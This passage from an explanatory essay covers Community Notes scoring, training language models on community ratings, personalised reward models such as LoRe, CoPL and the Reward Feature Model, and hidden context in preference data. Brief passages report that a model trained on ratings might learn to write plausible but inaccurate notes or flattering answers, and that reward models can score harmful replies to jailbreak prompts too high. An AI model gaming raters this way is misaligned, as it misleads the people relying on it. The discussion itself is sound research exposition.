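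The Community Notes model corrects for raters' viewpoints, but not for which people within each side choose to rate a note. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that contributors tend to pick notes written from the opposing viewpoint. Some are also urged to rate particular notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it after about a day, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible.

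### Using the scores to train language models

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while people continued to rate them. They also suggested training the models on the ratings, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would judge a draft, and the reward would be the expected intercept calculated from these predictions.

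Suppose the reward model predicts average ratings of 0.9 from the left and 0.2 from the right for one draft, and 0.7 from each side for another. With the same simplified raters as before, and ignoring the penalties, the expected intercepts are (0.9 + 0.2)/2 − 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.20, so training would favour the second draft. If 80% of the raters were on the left, a reward based on the average rating would favour the first, by 0.76 to 0.70.

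Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, also warned that a model might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are inaccurate, if raters can't tell the difference. It could also learn a bland style that offends nobody. They suggested rewarding some novelty as well as high scores, but the paper was a proposal with no experiments.

X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was similar among raters on the left but only about 0.01 among those on the right. But 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer often started later,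 because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and its notes collected fewer ratings. When a note has few ratings, the penalty keeps its intercept close to zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Li and Bakker describe their writer as a series of prompts, searches and filters, so its results do not show what training on intercepts would add. X's own writer comes closer to the proposal. It uses a version of the Grok language model with extra training based on Community Notes data, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 the writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using 22% of the ratings.

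This success can't be credited to the extra training alone. The system also uses an ordinary Grok model, predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, picks the best of up to three drafts from each model, and deletes notes that are doing badly. Data from Community Notes could also have entered the training in other ways than as an intercept reward. A fair test would compare two writers that differed only in that reward, and would check the notes' accuracy separately from their ratings. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its training signal comes from citations of scientific papers.)

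### When everyone rates too soon

Community Notes can discount the effect of viewpoint on ratings because raters' viewpoints differ, but it can't discount a mistake that all raters make, because its factors only explain differences between raters. Suppose a note about a breaking news story sounds authoritative, and raters on both sides give it an average of 0.9 within the first few hours. A month later, when more facts are known, both sides would give it 0.4. Ignoring the penalties, the note's intercept is 0.4 on the early ratings, just enough for display, and −0.1 on the later ones. Its factor is zero both times because the two sides agree. Support from both sides rules out political loyalty as the explanation, but both sides may still lack the same information.

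The same would happen if OpenAI replaced a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with an intercept. If flattery pleases people of every political view when they first read it, a flattering answer would get a high intercept. Notes are probably less prone to this problem, because raters judge a text about somebody else's post, whereas chatbot users often judge answers about their own work or decisions. Both systems are vulnerable to a persuasive falsehood that nobody has checked yet.

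To learn which notes or answers lose support over time, a developer needs ratings of the same notes or answers at different times. Recording when each rating was made is not enough if all the ratings come early. X could ask a random sample of raters to judge some notes again a month later. A chatbot company could do the same with answers, and its sample should include people who gave no thumbs-up or thumbs-down the first time.

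## Personal reward models: factorising raters and responses

Community Notes uses its raters' viewpoints to find notes that suit everyone. In 2025 several research groups instead used similar formulas to build reward models that score the same chatbot answer differently for different people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, explain the need for such models with a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one of two possible answers. If a chatbot always gives the more popular answer, 49% of people always get the one they like less. If it gives each answer in proportion to its popularity, everyone gets the one they like less about half of the time.

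### Computing a vector from the text

The Netflix competitors learned each film's vector from its past ratings. A developer can't do this for a pair of prompt and response, because nearly every pair is new. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out that if a language model has a vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words) and can read K of them at once, there are V^K possible texts. Even at the low end of their range, with 32,000 tokens and a limit of 2,048, this number has more than 9,000 digits.

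LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, therefore computes the item's vector from its text. It starts with an existing reward model and removes the last step, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a single score. This list, called an embedding, summarises the prompt and response. LoRe multiplies it by a learned matrix A to produce several scores, called basis rewards, which are the same for everyone. Each rater u has a vector of weights w_u, and the rater's personal reward for response y to prompt x is

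reward for u = w_u · R(x, y), where R(x, y) = A e(x, y)

and e(x, y) is the embedding. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a personal reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. Bose and colleagues chose the number of basis rewards, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data.

This is the personal part of the Netflix formula, with a network replacing the table of film vectors. LoRe has no bias terms, but a rater's generosity would cancel in any comparison anyway, and a basis reward that everyone gives weight to can represent general quality.

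Park, Liu and colleagues had already analysed rewards of this form in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), and shown how to fit a new rater's weights while keeping the shared part fixed. Their guarantees require the original raters to be diverse enough to cover every dimension of taste. If none of them cared about humour, for example, their comparisons would not train the model to represent humour in a basis reward, and no choice of weights could then describe a new rater who does care about it.

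### Two raters with opposite preferences

Suppose LoRe has two basis rewards that measure brevity and detail, though LoRe does not label them. Dan and Eve both ask how to cook salmon. Dan's weights are 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, and Eve's are the reverse.

| | Brevity | Detail | Dan's reward | Eve's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Long answer | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

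The short answer's reward is 2 points higher than the long one's for Dan and 1 point lower for Eve. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives a probability of 0.88 that Dan will choose the short answer and 0.73 that Eve will choose the long one. If a chatbot had to give both of them the same answer, the short one would be the better choice, but it would match their preferences only 57% of the time. Giving each of them the answer with the higher personal reward raises this to 81%.

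To train the system, the developer looks for the matrix and weights that minimise

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ −log σ(w_u · [R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)]),

where n_u is the number of comparisons by rater u. This is the usual loss for preference labels, except that each rater has their own weights and dividing by n_u gives every rater the same total influence. If Eve unexpectedly chooses the short answer, the loss is 1.31. Training then moves her weights towards brevity and also adjusts the matrix, which changes the basis rewards for everybody.

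For a new rater, the developer keeps the matrix fixed and fits only the weights. Suppose Fay compares four pairs of answers with the same basis rewards as the salmon answers, and chooses the short one three times. If her weight on brevity is w, the short answer's reward is higher by 3w − 2(1 − w), or 5w − 2. The best fit makes σ(5w − 2) equal to 0.75, so w is 0.62.

If Fay had made only one comparison and chosen the short answer, the best fit would be w = 1. The model would then give a 95% probability that she will choose the short answer next time, which is far too high after a single choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) addresses this problem by including uncertainty in the factorisation.

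Which answers Fay compares also matters. If one answer leads by 2 points on both brevity and detail, it leads by 2 points whatever her weights are, so her choice gives no information about them. Barreto and colleagues mention a system by Shenfeld and colleagues that uses the same factorisation and selects informative comparisons for each newcomer. Its training starts from a singular value decomposition, the technique Simon Funk adapted for the Netflix Prize.

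### LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on one set of simulated raters and two sets of real ones. The simulated raters came from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which collected answers from eight language models to each of 10,402 prompts and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated rater is a random set of weights on those ten reward models. The real raters were 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and 1,286 participants in PRISM, a project that collected feedback on live conversations with 21 language models.

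The table shows how often each method predicted a new rater's choice correctly. The shared model is an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) uses a network to turn a rater's past comparisons into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, represents each rater by an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it.

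| Raters | Comparisons from each new rater | Shared model (%) | VPL (%) | PAL (%) | LoRe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, most diverse | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Simulated, least diverse | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Reddit workers | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The simulated raters suit LoRe unusually well. Each is a weighted average of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, which is LoRe's formula with ten basis rewards. In the most diverse group, a single reward model has about 99% of a typical rater's weight, so the 1,000 new raters are nearly copies of the ten reward models. The comparisons were also easy, because each paired the rater's favourite of the eight answers with their least favourite.

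Accuracy was much lower for the Reddit workers. LoRe beat the shared model by only 2.4 points with 150 training examples from each of the 20 workers whose choices trained the basis rewards. Its lead was 6.2 points with 100 examples each, because the shared model was worse. About 2,000 examples were available from each worker, and a test with all of them would show whether personalisation still helps when the shared model has plenty of data.

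LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM is the most impressive result, and the most surprising, because it uses fewer than four comparisons from each new rater. Bose and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily as they added comparisons, so at least some of the gain seems to come from personalisation. They could have measured how much by giving every new rater the same average weights, which would make LoRe a shared model of the same form as the baseline. Any remaining lead would come from differences in training.

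LoRe does not always beat other methods. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used several personal reward models to choose the best of 64 candidate texts on XRec, a group of three datasets in which the same users appear repeatedly, and VPL was the strongest of the factorised models. The paper measured overlap with a reference text, not accuracy in predicting a person's choice, but the result suggests that the ranking of these methods depends on the test.

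### More raters or more comparisons?

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the same factorisation at about the same time as Bose's team and called it the Reward Feature Model. Its weights can be negative, so one feature for length could represent both Dan's and Eve's preferences, whereas LoRe needs a separate basis reward for brevity.

They also proved how the reliability of such a model depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of comparisons from each, n. Suppose a reward model has a certain average loss on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss over the whole population differs from this by at most

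(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(a/n + b))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here a is how much the loss varies, on average, between one rater's comparisons, and b is how much the average loss varies between raters. Barreto and colleagues scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With made-up values of a = 0.1, b = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Largest difference |
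|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same 100 people barely helps, because it shrinks only a/n. A developer can reduce the effect of differences between people only by recruiting more people.

Under the formula, the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one comparison from each of as many raters as possible. But one comparison each is not enough to learn personal tastes. The data would show what share of people prefer short answers about salmon and what share prefer short answers about tax, but not whether they are the same people. The formula also applies only to a reward model chosen in advance. For a model selected by training, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar limit that grows with the range of models the training could have selected. This range is wider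 for personal models, so if everyone agrees, they can need more data than a shared model to reach the same accuracy.

### Adapting from a few dozen comparisons

Barreto and colleagues tested these predictions with simulated raters so that they could control how many raters there were and how much they disagreed. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and made each rater like or dislike each feature. This allows 2^13, or 8,192, different raters. The reward model had to learn its own features from the comparisons, without being given these 13.

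As the theory predicts, accuracy on 500 new raters improved as the number of training raters grew. With ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. It adapted well with 30, and further comparisons helped only slightly.

Several alternatives failed with the same ten comparisons. When Barreto and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each new rater, it did no better than without retraining. Ordinary training teaches a reward model little about a feature that half the raters like and half dislike, because their choices cancel out. Developers therefore have to record from the start who made each comparison. The researchers also put a rater's ten choices into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but both predicted the rater's other choices at chance level. Those models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

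In a further test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters. They trained on all but one of these models and then adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The Reward Feature Model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. They argue that the reward models used as raters reflect the opinions of groups of real people, since developers trained them on human judgements. But each one averages over many people, which probably removes some of the disagreement that a personal model is meant to capture.

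### CoPL: similar raters on a graph

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, returned to GroupLens's idea of learning about one rater from similar ones, but their method can link raters who have judged none of the same items. Suppose Anna and Ben both compare answers A and B and prefer the same one, and Ben and Cara both compare answers C and D and also agree. Anna and Cara have no comparisons in common, but their agreement with Ben suggests that their tastes are similar.

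CoPL (collaborative preference learning) uses such chains. It builds a graph in which every rater and response is a point, with a positive link from each rater to the responses they chose and a negative link to those they rejected. Each point has a vector, which CoPL updates in each round using the vectors of the points linked to it. After four rounds, information about Anna has travelled through C, Ben and E to Cara. A language model then scores the text of a response, using the rater's vector to select one of eight small add-on modules in each layer. Because the model scores the text itself, it can score responses that are not in the graph.

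For a new rater, CoPL averages the vectors of existing raters, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the new rater's. Suppose Fay makes two choices. The system's predicted probabilities for those choices are 0.8 and 0.7 for Anna, 0.7 and 0.7 for Ben, and 0.1 and 0.7 for Cara. Multiplying each rater's two probabilities gives 0.56, 0.49 and 0.07, so Anna, Ben and Cara would get weights of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. Choi and colleagues' experiments used a setting that exaggerates the differences, which would change the weights to 0.87, 0.13 and almost zero and make Fay's vector nearly a copy of Anna's.

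The 10,000 training raters and the 100 new raters were all simulated. The table gives accuracy for the new raters, who each supplied 8 or 16 comparisons. The last column gives the accuracy of training a separate reward model for each group, knowing which raters belonged to that group.

| Data | What simulated raters prefer | Shared model (%) | VPL (%) | CoPL (%) | Model for each group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
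| Reddit summaries | Short or long summaries | 50.1 | 49.4 | 96.7 | 72.6 |
| UltraFeedback, two groups | Helpfulness or honesty | 62.8 | 60.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback, four groups | One of four qualities | 55.7 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| PersonalLLM | A mix of four reward models | 63.0 | 71.3 | 75.7 | – |

The Reddit result shows how much simulated raters can inflate a method's accuracy. CoPL reached 97% with simulated raters who cared only about length, whereas LoRe reached 67% with the real workers. The systems and the exact data differ, but real people judge a summary by more than its length and sometimes contradict themselves. The 72.6% in the last column is also suspicious, because a model trained only on people who always choose the shorter summary should easily learn that preference. Choi and colleagues suggest that small language models miss subtle differences of style, but length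 is an obvious difference, and CoPL used the same small model.

In the two-group UltraFeedback test, CoPL's benefit over the shared model came from comparisons where the groups disagreed. For raters in the training data, CoPL predicted 56.9% of these correctly, against 49.9% for the shared model. When the groups agreed, CoPL did slightly worse, at 71.2% against 74.5%. Small groups also benefited less. In the four-group test, accuracy for raters who cared about truthfulness was 57.2% when all groups were the same size, and 52.6% when these raters were a tenth of the population.

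CoPL still needs different people to judge the same responses. In the Reddit test, 10,000 raters made about 80,000 comparisons of fewer than 20,000 pairs, so each pair had about four judgements. But users of a public chatbot almost never see the same two responses as anyone else. Choi and colleagues suggest linking responses with similar meanings, which would make CoPL more like LoRe, which uses embeddings.

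### Personal scores without ratings

LoRe, the Reward Feature Model and CoPL use methods from collaborative filtering, but they learn from choices between two responses rather than from ratings. Their success therefore doesn't show that ratings can replace preference labels.

A developer could train a similar model on ratings by predicting

μ + b_u + w_u · R(x, y),

where μ is the average rating and b_u is the rater's generosity. This version could use a lone thumbs-up, but it would have to estimate generosity from very little data. If a new user gives a thumbs-up to each of the first four answers she sees, she may be generous or the answers may suit her taste. Four comparisons would not raise this question. None of the three teams tested such a model.

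Simulated raters could not show whether pairing works for personal reward models. The software computes their choices from scores, so their ratings and comparisons always agree, whereas Bansal and colleagues found that real people's often disagree. PRISM could be more informative, but Bose and colleagues do not explain how they obtained its pairs. If they derived the pairs from scores that participants gave to individual responses, LoRe's ten-point lead would be evidence that pairing works.

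### Checking against people

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated raters behave like people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to test image recognition. Methods that improved at the unrealistic task of telling apart 120 breeds of dog also improved at useful tasks. PersonalLLM's raters are at least more varied than those produced by the common alternative of asking a language model to play people of different ages and professions. A majority of PersonalLLM's raters agreed on the best answer for only about half of the prompts, while a majority of the people played by a language model agreed for nearly 90%.

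*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested adaptation on five of PersonalLLM's simulated raters, with 50 comparisons from each. Two of the methods it compared became less accurate after adapting, even though these raters never contradict themselves.

Other 2026 work relies on real people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the PRISM participants and the Reddit workers. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and separates shared preferences from those on which people differ. PRISM is one of its target datasets. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks whether reward models' judgements of personalised answers match people's.

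The most discouraging evidence comes from *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), where small reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised responses achieved a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the real ratings (1 would mean identical rankings). Large language models acting as judges did about as well. Part of the difficulty is that the trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The researchers conclude that, ideally, the person for whom a response was personalised should judge it.

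### Circumstances the prompt omits

Koren's Netflix model let a rater's vector change from day to day, whereas LoRe and the Reward Feature Model give each rater one fixed set of weights. A rater's preferences can still vary with the prompt, because the basis rewards depend on it. For example, one basis reward could favour short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice. A version of PAL also lets each rater's ideal point depend on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

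But suppose Dan asks how to cook salmon on Tuesday, when he is standing at the stove and wants the short answer, and again on Sunday, when he is planning a dinner party and wants the long one. The prompt, the responses and Dan's weights are the same on both days, so the model must give each response the same score both times. If it learns from equal numbers of Tuesday and Sunday choices, it sets his weight on brevity to 0.4, which gives the two answers equal scores. If it learns only from Tuesday choices, it sets the weight to 1 and predicts with 95% confidence that he will want the short answer on Sunday.

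Simulated raters would not expose this mistake, because they make the same choice whenever they see the same prompt and responses. More comparisons from Dan would not correct it either if they came from the same mix of days.

If the developer records the situation, the model can add a vector for it to the rater's weights, much as a factorisation machine does:

reward for u in situation c = (w_u + v_c) · R(x, y).

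Suppose being in a hurry adds 0.4 to the weight on brevity and subtracts 0.4 from the weight on detail. Eve's weight on brevity rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and her weight on detail falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the short answer now leads by 2.2 to 1.2. The system can predict this even if all of Eve's comparisons came from unhurried days, because it can learn the effect of hurry from other people. Like other shared adjustments, this one will be wrong for someone who reacts to hurry in the opposite way.

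The rater's part of the model can also be updated more often. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a small set of personal parameters from a few past comparisons each time the model is used, without retraining the model for each person. (The "context" in the title is the rater's past comparisons.) The method is designed to adapt to new users and feedback, not to detect hurry. But if a developer gave it only Dan's choices from the past half hour, the parameters might reflect that he is at the stove, even though nobody recorded it.

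This would work only if Dan had made enough choices in that half hour. With only one or two, the model could become as overconfident as it was about Fay. Adding last month's choices would again average his Tuesday and Sunday preferences. A developer could start from his long-term weights and let each recent choice move them slightly, which would limit the effect of a single unusual choice. The chatbot could also ask whether he wants the quick version.

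## Unstated context in reward models

The reward model received the same input for Dan's two requests for a salmon recipe, although he was at the stove for one and planning a party for the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a circumstance hidden context because it affects people's judgements but is not part of the reward model's input. When a developer pools comparisons from many annotators, each annotator's identity is also hidden context, as are their instructions if different groups had different ones.

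One example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' choices, it will give less information about the grants. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need that information lose a great deal.

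### Counting wins

Suppose response A is an ordinary recipe, and response B is the same recipe with a long section on avoiding nuts. The hidden context is whether anyone eating has a nut allergy. The table gives each response's value on a five-point scale.

| Context | Share of cases | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an allergy | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| Somebody has an allergy | 40% | 1 | 5 |

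If people rate the responses, A's mean is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and B's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. If they compare the responses, A wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. Training directly on the ratings therefore produces a reward model that favours B, while turning each person's two ratings into a comparison and training on those comparisons produces one that favours A.

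Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for any number of items, scores learned from pooled comparisons rank the items by Borda count. An item's Borda count is its average chance of beating another item.

1. Pooling reduces the results for each pair to one number, p(a, b), the share of contexts in which a beats b.

2. Training raises an item's score if it wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers it if it wins less often. At the best fit, the predicted and actual wins match for every item a: Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c), where both sums run over a's opponents c.

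3. Suppose a has more actual wins than b, but its score is no higher. Then a's predicted chance against every third item is no better than b's, and its predicted chance against b is at most one half. The scores therefore predict no more wins for a than for b, which contradicts step 2. So a must have the higher score.

The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often, that the mix of contexts is the same for every pair, that the developer has unlimited data, and that the model can give each item any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that pairs that appear more often influence the scores more.

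An item's score also depends on which other items are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which item a is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, item b is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and item c is always worth 2. Item a has the highest mean and beats each of the others in 60% of contexts. Item b beats a in 40% and c in 90%, so its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for a, and the fitted model scores b about 0.15 higher than a. Without c, a would come first, so adding a third, worse response can change which of two good responses the reward model favours.

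Because the scores work like the results of a vote, annotators can also gain by lying. Someone who wants B to score higher than A can claim to prefer even terrible responses over A.

### When the mean is the better guide

For the recipes, the mean is the better guide if the ratings reflect how much each response helps or harms people. Over 100 cases, B totals 320 points and A totals 220, so a warning that mildly annoys 60 people and protects 40 is worth including.

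The same numbers could come from ratings of two jokes. Perhaps the 40% who like B use the ends of the scale, while the others keep their ratings close together. If a one-point gap from the majority reflects as strong a preference as a three-point gap from the minority, the majority's preference counts for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the minority's for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so A should win. The mean is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of value from everyone. When it doesn't, counting wins is safer, because each person has equal influence however they use the scale.

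The usual corrections do not determine whether A or B should win. Subtracting each rater's mean leaves the gaps unchanged, so B still wins. Also dividing by each rater's spread makes every gap the same size, so A wins again. This second correction is right for the jokes but wrong for the allergy, and the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

If the hidden context only adds random variation, the choice between means and wins may not matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that both give the same order if each item's variation is independent and follows the same distribution, and that distribution is not too unusual. An allergy breaks this condition because it raises one recipe's value and lowers the other's.

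The 60–40 result also depends on people always choosing the response that is worth more to them. Suppose instead that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, using the values in the table. If nobody at the meal has an allergy, people then choose A 73% of the time. Otherwise, they choose B 98% of the time. A wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 45% of comparisons, so the comparisons agree with the mean. The majority sometimes choose B, which shows that their preference for A is weak. If everyone were twice as sensitive to differences in value, A would win 53%, and the comparisons would again disagree with the mean.

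Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much value can be lost by pooling the preferences of people who choose in this noisy way. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of what the method selects. Values run from 0 to 1, and β sets how sensitive people's choices are to differences in value. With β = 5, someone picks an item worth 1 over an item worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

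If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.5 for β = 5. For the Borda count, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves an upper limit of exactly twice this amount, for people whose choices come from noisy rankings. A developer who follows the Borda count could therefore end up with a response worth only about a fifth as much, on average, as the best one. Developers usually also limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no rival mix beats, keeps the distortion close to the minimum. These are worst cases, so ordinary losses may be much smaller.

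Public leaderboards pool people's comparisons of whole chatbots in the same way. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found in *Personalized Benchmarking* that individual users' Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the pooled ranking. With Elo scores, the correlation was 0.43. Such a large difference between two similar scoring methods suggests that some of the apparent disagreement is noise in the individual rankings.

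### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another version learns a probability for each of ten fixed score levels. The range represents variation between contexts, so unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it need not shrink as the developer collects more data.

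They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. At first the reward models could infer the instruction from the prompt, since most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

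The next step was to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The "low end" in the table is the score that the model predicts a response will exceed with 99% probability.

| Training data | Score used | Harmful response ahead (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
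| Helpfulness | Single | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness | Single | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | Single | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both | Normal range, mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Both | Normal range, low end | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Both | Ten levels, mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Both | Ten levels, low end | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Using the low end helps because harmful answers score differently under the two kinds of judgement, so their scores vary more. Suppose a refusal has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its low end is 1.5 − 2.33 × 1.5, or about −2, which is below the refusal's low end of about −0.2.

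The models also detected the mixture without any record of the instructions. In the normal version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

The best result reduces mistakes from 47 to 25 out of 187. This is encouraging, but the team did not train a chatbot with these scores. Using the low end could also do harm where the disagreement has a different cause. Suppose information about Pell Grants is worth −1 point to 80% of students and 10 points to the other 20%. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the low end of a normal distribution with these values is about −9. A cautious chatbot would leave the information out, although no student loses more than 1 point by reading it.

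The ranges may not match the true values either, because the method treats the scores of two responses as independent when a single context affects both. In the recipe example, A is truly worth 3 or 1 and B is worth 2 or 5. If these values were independent, A would win only when it was worth 3 and B was worth 2, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A actually wins 60% of the time, so training would produce other ranges that fit better than the true ones. It is therefore better to use a wide range as a reason to look for missing context, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend, than as a measurement of what each context would give.

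### Stating the context

Even a perfect range could not settle which recipe to give Dan tonight. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose identifying the context first and then judging the responses within it. They show that the error in the predicted gap between two responses is at most the sum of two parts:

|D(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(g)|.

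Here c is the true context, g is the model's guess at it, D is the true gap and M is the predicted gap. The first part is the model's judging error when the context is known, and the second is the effect of guessing the wrong context.

Suppose Dan is at the stove, and the short recipe is 3 points better for him than the long one. Given that context, the model would predict a gap of 2.5. Without it, the model wrongly infers that he is planning a party and predicts −1. Of the total error of 4, 0.5 comes from misjudging the recipes and 3.5 from inferring the wrong context. If the model predicted the same gap for a party, the wrong inference would add no error.

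To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student taking a nutrition class should get the response with nutritional facts, and a student entering a business competition should get the one about the food industry. Each context is either a short criterion or a longer description of the situation. In a small check, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

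| Model | No context (%) | Criterion stated (%) | Situation stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral, trained on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

Accuracy without context is close to 50% because the dataset contains each pair of responses with both labels. Descriptions of situations were harder to use than criteria because the model has to infer the person's needs from them. Training on reversals almost removed this difficulty, though the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. On another group's dataset, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

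The models sometimes ignored the context. Without any added instruction, UltraRM scored the response people had originally preferred higher in 77.1% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With an instruction to provide bad examples and rate poor responses higher, that figure fell only to 71.9%. The Mistral model trained on reversals fell to 51.8%, but a model that fully followed the instruction would have fallen far below 50%.

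Inferring the context was harder than using it. On the ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons, the Mistral model trained on reversals was right 77.2% of the time without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two responses. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. This last figure is inflated, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal that choice.

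A user's past choices can help a model infer unstated context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose on each user's behalf. Its average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. For two of the users, accuracy without a profile was only 31% and 37%, because the model's default assumptions conflicted with their preferences.

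The prompt alone is sometimes enough to infer the context. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, each for a different group of raters, and uses the prompt to set each model's weight. This could distinguish requests for jokes from requests for legal advice, but it would give Dan's two identical requests the same weights.

### Recording raters' characteristics

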